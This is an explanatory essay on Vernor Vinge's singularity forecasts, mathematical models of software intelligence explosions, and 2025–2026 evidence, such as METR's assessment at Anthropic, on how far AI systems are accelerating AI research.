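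The argument explains well why one company or country would not stop alone. It is less convincing about an agreement among all of them, which would depend on whether they could detect cheating. Vinge simply asserted that such an agreement would fail. He allowed that people could influence how the singularity happens, comparing them to whoever sets off an avalanche, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

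### Amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought it "very likely" that intelligence amplification would reach superhumanity more easily than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving that mind ought to be easier than finding out what it is and then building a machine with all its abilities.

Some of Vinge's proposals were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought the Internet was advancing so fast that it might bring about the singularity before anything else did. His more radical proposals involved links into the brain. He estimated that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes.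 Adding a high-bandwidth channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder. He had hoped that amplification would also prove safer, but he was not sure it would.

His reasoning has not held up well. AI researchers did not first have to work out what a human mind is, because they could train large neural networks on examples without understanding the brain. In chess, teams of humans and computers did compete in tournaments, and for some years they beat computers playing alone, but the programs improved until a human partner added little.

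He was right that progress in AI would feed into amplification. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These biologists are using AI to extend their own intelligence.

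Vinge's list of routes shifted toward machines. In 2005 he still included bioscience as a form of amplification. By 2010 he had dropped it as a route, saying that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs". He replaced it among the four routes with "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors spread through everyday objects until the physical world becomes intelligent. He also noted that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has more room to grow. But he thought several routes might succeed and produce many kinds of mind, so he now suggested that the best precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago.

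### Signs that no singularity is coming

In 1993 Vinge described what people would see if the singularity never came. He considered the possibility that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed, which might make the computers of the time ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If so, or if the philosophical critics of machine minds were right, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complicated design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, and probably a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up" and progress would end.

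In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge put more of the blame on software. In his scenario, programmers fail to make good use of faster machines, and ever larger projects collapse. Customers then stop paying for better hardware, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) fails even though no physical limit is in sight. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. After that he saw three possible futures: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a long golden age, or repeated cycles of disaster and recovery, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, but he thought many catastrophes were plausible.

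Hardware has not leveled off. In 2010 Vinge was pleased that computing had reached petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second. In the June 2026 supercomputer ranking from TOP500 (2026), a Chinese machine called LineShine is first with 2,198 petaflops, roughly 37 million times the speed of the fastest machine in June 1993. On the most pessimistic estimate Vinge reported, it would still need to be a few hundred times faster to match a human brain.

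One hardware trend, processor clock speed, did flatten when Vinge said it might. Speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot, and manufacturers turned to using many processors at once. LineShine has almost 14 million cores, but its chips run at 1.55 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop computer of 2003.

Growth now also depends heavily on spending. Individual chips improve by about 35 percent a year, based on the doubling time in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so most of the increase must come from buying more chips. Vinge's warning sign is absent, but it could still appear if buyers lost interest.

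The software sign is harder to judge. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge proposed a gloomy counterpart to Moore's law, in which the effectiveness of software grows at best with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would bring the same gain, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle. The recent record looks a little like this. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year while the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year. That is about 20 points for every tenfold increase in computing, though better algorithms account for some of the gain.

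But on this index, as with chess ratings, the odds of success rise steeply as points rise steadily. The other failures in Vinge's chain have not followed, because customers have found these gains worth buying and demand for hardware has soared.

Vinge made a better forecast in the same talk. He expected "the end of software engineering" for the largest and vaguest projects as a singularity approached. Programming would become more like evolution, embryology or teaching, and would use far more computing power than even the most wasteful programmers of 2005. Training a large neural network fits this description well. His worry about trusting such software with people's lives also applies to neural networks, because their makers often can't explain why they give a particular answer.

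Vinge's forecasts about society have a mixed record. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. AI systems now do much work that once required a degree, but mass unemployment had not followed by December 2026. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster, having seen the time they took to spread shrink from decades to about eighteen months, though he joked that he might be losing his imagination. This forecast is too vague to test. He did foresee that the singularity would become a familiar idea before it happened, and executives of AI companies now discuss superintelligence as a business goal.

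Vinge died in March 2024, a year after the end of his original thirty-year forecast. By December 2026, no machine or enhanced person had surpassed humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he set in 2007. His wider forecast runs to the end of 2030.

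## Mathematical models of runaway self-improvement

Vinge, Chalmers and Good argued in words that each improvement in machine intelligence would bring the next one sooner. Later writers turned the argument into equations. These show how strong the feedback would have to be for an explosion to happen, but not whether one will. They also make explicit an assumption about time that is easy to miss in the verbal versions.

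Let A stand for how good AI systems are at AI research. In the simplest model, the better the systems already are, the faster they improve, and a number called r measures how much faster. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If r is 2, doubling A makes improvement four times as fast, and if r is 0, good systems improve no faster than bad ones. In symbols:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is that speed when A equals 1. (This k has nothing to do with the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.)

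When r is below 1, A rises forever but its percentage growth keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, percentage growth stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, percentage growth rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last and A reaches infinity in finite time.

To find that date, note that the time A needs to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed, or dA/(k·A^r). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives a finite total if r is above 1:

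t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

With A₀ = 1, k = 1 per year and r = 1.5, the fraction is 1/0.5, so A reaches infinity after two years. The first doubling takes seven months, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before.

| Time elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |
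| 24 months | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After six months the three curves are still so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. The date is also very sensitive to r when r is near 1. With the same starting values, it is ten years away if r = 1.1 and a hundred years away if r = 1.01. The real process would stop before it reached infinity, but possibly not until A had grown several hundredfold or more.

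### Jones's model with AI as the workforce

The equation leaves open what r is. Most recent attempts to find out start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.7 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", researchers' tendency to find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.5, then once technology is four times as advanced, the same team achieves half the percentage growth.

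With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1, so progress slows. This is the mathematical form of Thorstad's objection about ideas. Jones attributed steady growth to continued growth in the number of researchers.

AI could change where the researchers come from. Suppose a program can do a human researcher's job, and let A now measure the program's efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. With a fixed stock of computing power C, the research workforce is C·A. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

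dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress runs away if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the extra difficulty slows it. For example, r is 1.25 when λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, but 0.75 when those values are swapped. This kind of runaway progress requires no new chips, which is why writers on the subject call it a software intelligence explosion.

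*The Singularity Has a Distribution* illustrates the model with values from an earlier working paper, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. If software quality initially grows fast enough to double every four and a half months, the curve reaches infinity in just under 17 months. A λ above 1 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, the opposite of Jones's duplication effect.

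### Does software research pay for itself?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to work out whether software progress would speed up or slow down once AI does the research. They begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If every doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1 and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The threshold is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce.

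Eth and Davidson sum this up in a number they also call r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. In Jones's terms, their r is λ/β, while the exponent in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether there is an explosion, but they can imply very different speeds if put into the same formula. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Eth and Davidson's number is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. With A₀ and k both at 1, the exponent gives a blow-up after about 3.3 years, while using 2 by mistake would give one year. Here, r will continue to mean the exponent, and Eth and Davidson's number will be called the "research return".

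Researchers can measure the research return before AI does any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure to a best guess of between 1 and 4. They reasoned that techniques applied after a model's main training might raise it by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might raise it by up to another factor of two. Both adjustments are judgment calls, and without them the image recognition range extends below 1.

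Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate again, because all this progress happened while researchers were getting more computing power for experiments every year. In a software explosion, the supply of computing power would be fixed. They respond that more efficient software lets each experiment use less of it, and that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson still cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether a software explosion would occur.

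The other bottleneck Eth and Davidson consider is training time, since a leading model can take months to train. They argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could make the next model ten times as large in computing terms and still finish training in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson think this bottleneck would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

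Software could improve dramatically even in a fizzle. If the research return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, are more doubtful in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). One of their measures of research effort is the number of papers published in a field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a design feature that came from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Jones built his model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. Applied to an AI workforce that grows a thousandfold, it implies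 that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Their strongest objection is about computing power. From AI companies' spending, they estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and people for one-third. If AI multiplies only the people's input, then on a standard assumption about how the two inputs combine, the research return falls to a third. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of this return for language models as 1.89. A third of that is 0.63, well below the 1 needed for self-improvement to accelerate.

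The chance of an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes for each other. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they are hardly substitutes at all, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power. Which model is right depends on whether progress needs full-size experiments, and nobody outside the AI companies has good data on that.

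Tadepalli disputes a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve, because the tasks humans still have to do would limit progress if only efficiency rose, and the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability did.

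He puts the return at 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs across the published evidence, 49 percent of his simulations ended in an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It is also probably too high, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

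Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback is somewhat below the threshold for an explosion. On their rough figures, reaching it would require AI systems to raise research productivity by 15 percent for every point they gain on Epoch AI's capability index. So far they have raised it by about 9 percent per point at most, though that figure seems to be increasing. All these estimates are so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that they rule out neither an explosion nor progress that peters out.

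### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, any growth that keeps outpacing exponential growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in August 2026, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that this is a side effect of choosing a power of A. His counterexample is:

dA/dt = A·log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But dividing both sides by A shows that log A grows in proportion to its own size. This means log A grows exponentially, so both log A and A are finite on every date. If A starts at 10 and time runs in years, A is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

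The difference between growth that outruns every exponential and growth that reaches infinity by a particular date would hardly reassure anyone living through it, but it matters for interpreting the evidence. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the measure would outrun every exponential but would never reach infinity, though it could easily be mistaken for a curve that does.

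Growth like A·log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A as the community grows. Ord admits that this requires a narrow set of conditions. A little duplicated research, or some depletion of the easier ideas, would be enough to prevent it. His stronger argument doesn't depend on the exact form of the equation.

### Generation time

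All the equations so far assume that each improvement immediately starts helping with the next. In practice, improvements arrive in steps, because people or AI systems must design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If every generation takes at least a fixed amount of time, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date, no matter how large the gains are. For A to reach infinity in a finite period, the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period.

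Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and so on. After each generation, the time left until month 24 equals the length of the generation just finished, so the total approaches 24 months but never passes it. If each generation also doubles capability, capability becomes infinite at month 24. The same happens if each generation adds only a fixed amount, because infinitely many equal amounts add up to infinity.

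Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month, perhaps because training and testing can't go any faster. The first four generations are unaffected, and the fifth takes a month instead of about three weeks.

| Generations finished | Capability, if each doubles it | Month reached, no minimum | Month reached, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
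| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | just under 24 | 38.5 |

At month 24, when capability would have become infinite without the minimum doubling time, it is 32 times the starting level. From then on it doubles every month, which is exponential growth at twelve times the initial rate. Capability still increases a millionfold in a little over three years from the start.

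Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if they shorten fast enough. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), more than 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit. The same condition applies to Eth and Davidson's answer about training time. Training runs that are each somewhat faster than the last could make progress extremely fast, but progress would reach infinity in a finite time only if the runs shortened fast enough.

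Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If every generation takes 12 months and capability first doubles, then quadruples, then rises sixteenfold, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 to 3, the same figures as in the table. But capability is only 8 times the starting level after two years, and it remains finite at every later date. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, makes the related point that a bigger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. The next generation may even take longer if better systems take longer to check.

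*The Singularity Has a Distribution* reaches the same conclusion by adding a fixed delay between an improvement and the moment the improved software joins the workforce. Any delay removes the infinity, however strong the feedback. With a three-month delay, the curve that would have reached infinity in under 17 months settles into a pattern in which the logarithm of software quality doubles about every 6.4 months. A hundredfold improvement over the starting level would then become a ten-thousandfold one in that time.

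Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. An AI system can take seconds to rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives it tools and instructions, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

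He therefore expects any explosion to have three phases. Progress speeds up while AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once they can fall no further, growth continues at a steady but much higher exponential rate. Finally, it levels off as the systems approach some limit. Possible limits include the data available for training and the best that neural networks can do, and any of them might stop the process well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows. This is the most modest of the forecasts based on these equations, but it still assumes that each generation improves on the last by about the same proportion, which Chalmers could not prove either.

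### What the equations leave out

Most of these models describe growing efficiency rather than growing intelligence. When C·A replaces L, growth in A means more researchers, but they are no cleverer than the first one. Ord says "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a better name. He treats the result as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that brought greater gains.

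Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether the correction strengthens or weakens the feedback. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. A researcher who is twice as clever may be worth far more than two ordinary ones, which would strengthen the feedback. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would weaken it.

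Bottlenecks like those Thorstad described can also cut an explosion short. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up some parts of training a model until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. They also think AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, without improving as much at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. The equation for A could then describe a real explosion, but most people would mainly notice better software and more mathematical proofs.

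What A measures also matters. Replacing A with its logarithm can't create or remove an infinity, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. But some measures can become infinite without the system's ability being unlimited. If A is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes at that kind of task. Ord warns that the time horizon published by the testing organization METR, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is roughly this sort of measure. It could become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

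A few years of data also cannot show that a curve is heading for infinity, since the feedback could weaken later. Chance adds further uncertainty. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* replaces smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. If each discovery improves software by 1 percent, the randomness mostly averages out, and the blow-up almost always comes 15 to 18 months after the start. If each discovery doubles software quality, the blow-up comes after 19 months on average, but the range is about 10 to 32 months.

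In the same model, an observer would need to see nine of these doublings to tell an explosion from steady growth with 95 percent reliability, even if they knew the initial rate of discovery and how much each discovery would speed up the next in an explosion. On average, the ninth doubling arrives after 17.3 months, leaving less than two months of warning.

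## AI systems that help build their successors, 2025 to 2026

Every growth equation for the machine hypothesis includes a number for how strongly improvements in AI speed up the work of improving it further. Until recently nobody could measure this number directly, because AI systems did hardly any of that work. By 2026 they did much of it at the leading companies, and outside evaluators had begun to measure the effect.

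### Who does what in the research cycle

Building a model starts with an idea for a better architecture, dataset or training method. Someone writes the code, tests the idea on a small model and studies the results. The company then combines the successful changes in one large pretraining run, which teaches the new model to predict text. Next, reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing tasks. After testing and deployment, the model can help build its successor.

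AI took on the coding first, and even there the benefit was doubtful in early 2025. In a randomized METR trial that ran from February to June of that year, AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20 percent. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began that August with newer tools. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the new data were unreliable.

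Later evidence is less direct. By July 2026 Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in one of its *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. That is far less than eightfold, as expected if code is only part of research and some of the extra code is worth little. Another METR note, from March, estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in a well-known coding benchmark.

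Progress has been slower on the parts of research that depend on judgment. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In autumn 2026, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic, though researchers there described "signs of life".

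### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That conclusion comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of AI speeding up AI research at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

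The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

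METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors had probably mattered when it began in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the estimates of a doubled rate and an 80 percent share to calculate that AI assistance alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

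Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

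Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In May, though, METR (2026) had said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The result was larger than some well-informed people expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

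Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

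The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

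### How much help a doubling requires

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, then algorithms must improve three times as fast to make up the difference. After allowing for other causes of the speed-up, Cotra estimates a factor of two to three.

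Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since METR has found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The calculation also depends heavily on labor's share of the research input. If that share is only a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from companies' spending, the calculation uses a cube instead of a square, and the range is 8 to 27.

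Cotra's point about easy ideas also implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster pace. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset the increasing difficulty of research. A faster pace uses up ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows much as before. Progress could therefore stay at twice its earlier speed even while the feedback loop gets stronger every month, if harder problems absorb all the gain.

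### Other explanations for the acceleration

Something other than AI assistance could have produced the steeper line. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when their scores on Epoch AI's index started rising about twice as fast. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the break. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. If AI assistance had sped up the whole field a second time, the best scores should be rising at four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its rate only once. Anthropic may have gotten its gains from reinforcement learning later.

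Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not focused on. This supports nostalgebraist's account of 2024 and shows that a change in training methods can sustain faster progress for a long time without any help from AI systems that do research.

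Both explanations could be partly right. METR thought that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 percent figure refers to the pace about a year later. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. But METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, so the public has little basis for ruling out nostalgebraist's explanation.

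A single exceptional model could also make a trend look steeper. Anthropic's Mythos is much larger than the models before it, and its score was unusually high. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this fit the data quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's main estimate.

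### Longer tasks and better prediction

METR published two more sets of results in late November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

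Models did worse at work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The long time horizons therefore apply to work that a computer can grade, which is a large part of AI research but probably not the part that limits it most.

The other results concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

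In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options a model is effectively choosing among fell by 2 percent a year before the change and by 14 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

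In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have spent several months catching up by running larger and larger versions. If so, the steep line shows delayed human work arriving at once, and it should flatten when OpenAI has caught up. The timing fits well, although gw doesn't claim to be certain.

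Falling loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and made the same point about what loss doesn't measure.

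In 2026 OpenAI's loss improved sharply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. METR proposed an explanation on December 5, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, so a better predictor of text may not score proportionally better. Until somebody tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement is poor evidence that ability accelerated by anything like as much.

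### Who supplies the ideas

The growth models treat an AI system as a researcher, whose work includes coming up with ideas. METR's evaluation-design task comes close to testing that ability on its own, and the AI models failed it. A more direct test would ask an AI model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might recall it.

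METR tested public models, and companies have stronger ones, but the failure is consistent with what METR found inside Anthropic. A laboratory can work twice as fast if AI does the engineering and people decide what is worth building. Those human decisions then become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described.

### Naam's objection

The best-known case against a runaway is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects very fast progress. But he argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

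Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is the strongest reply to that claim. It weakens his main argument much less, since Cotra also starts from the premise that ideas get harder to find. She and Naam disagree about how much AI already contributes. If Anthropic's researchers really get ten times as much done, the loop is much stronger than outsiders had reason to think in September.

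Naam's figure of five to ten is also higher than another careful estimate, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues, that the feedback needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The two calculations use different models, so the gap mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the loop. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

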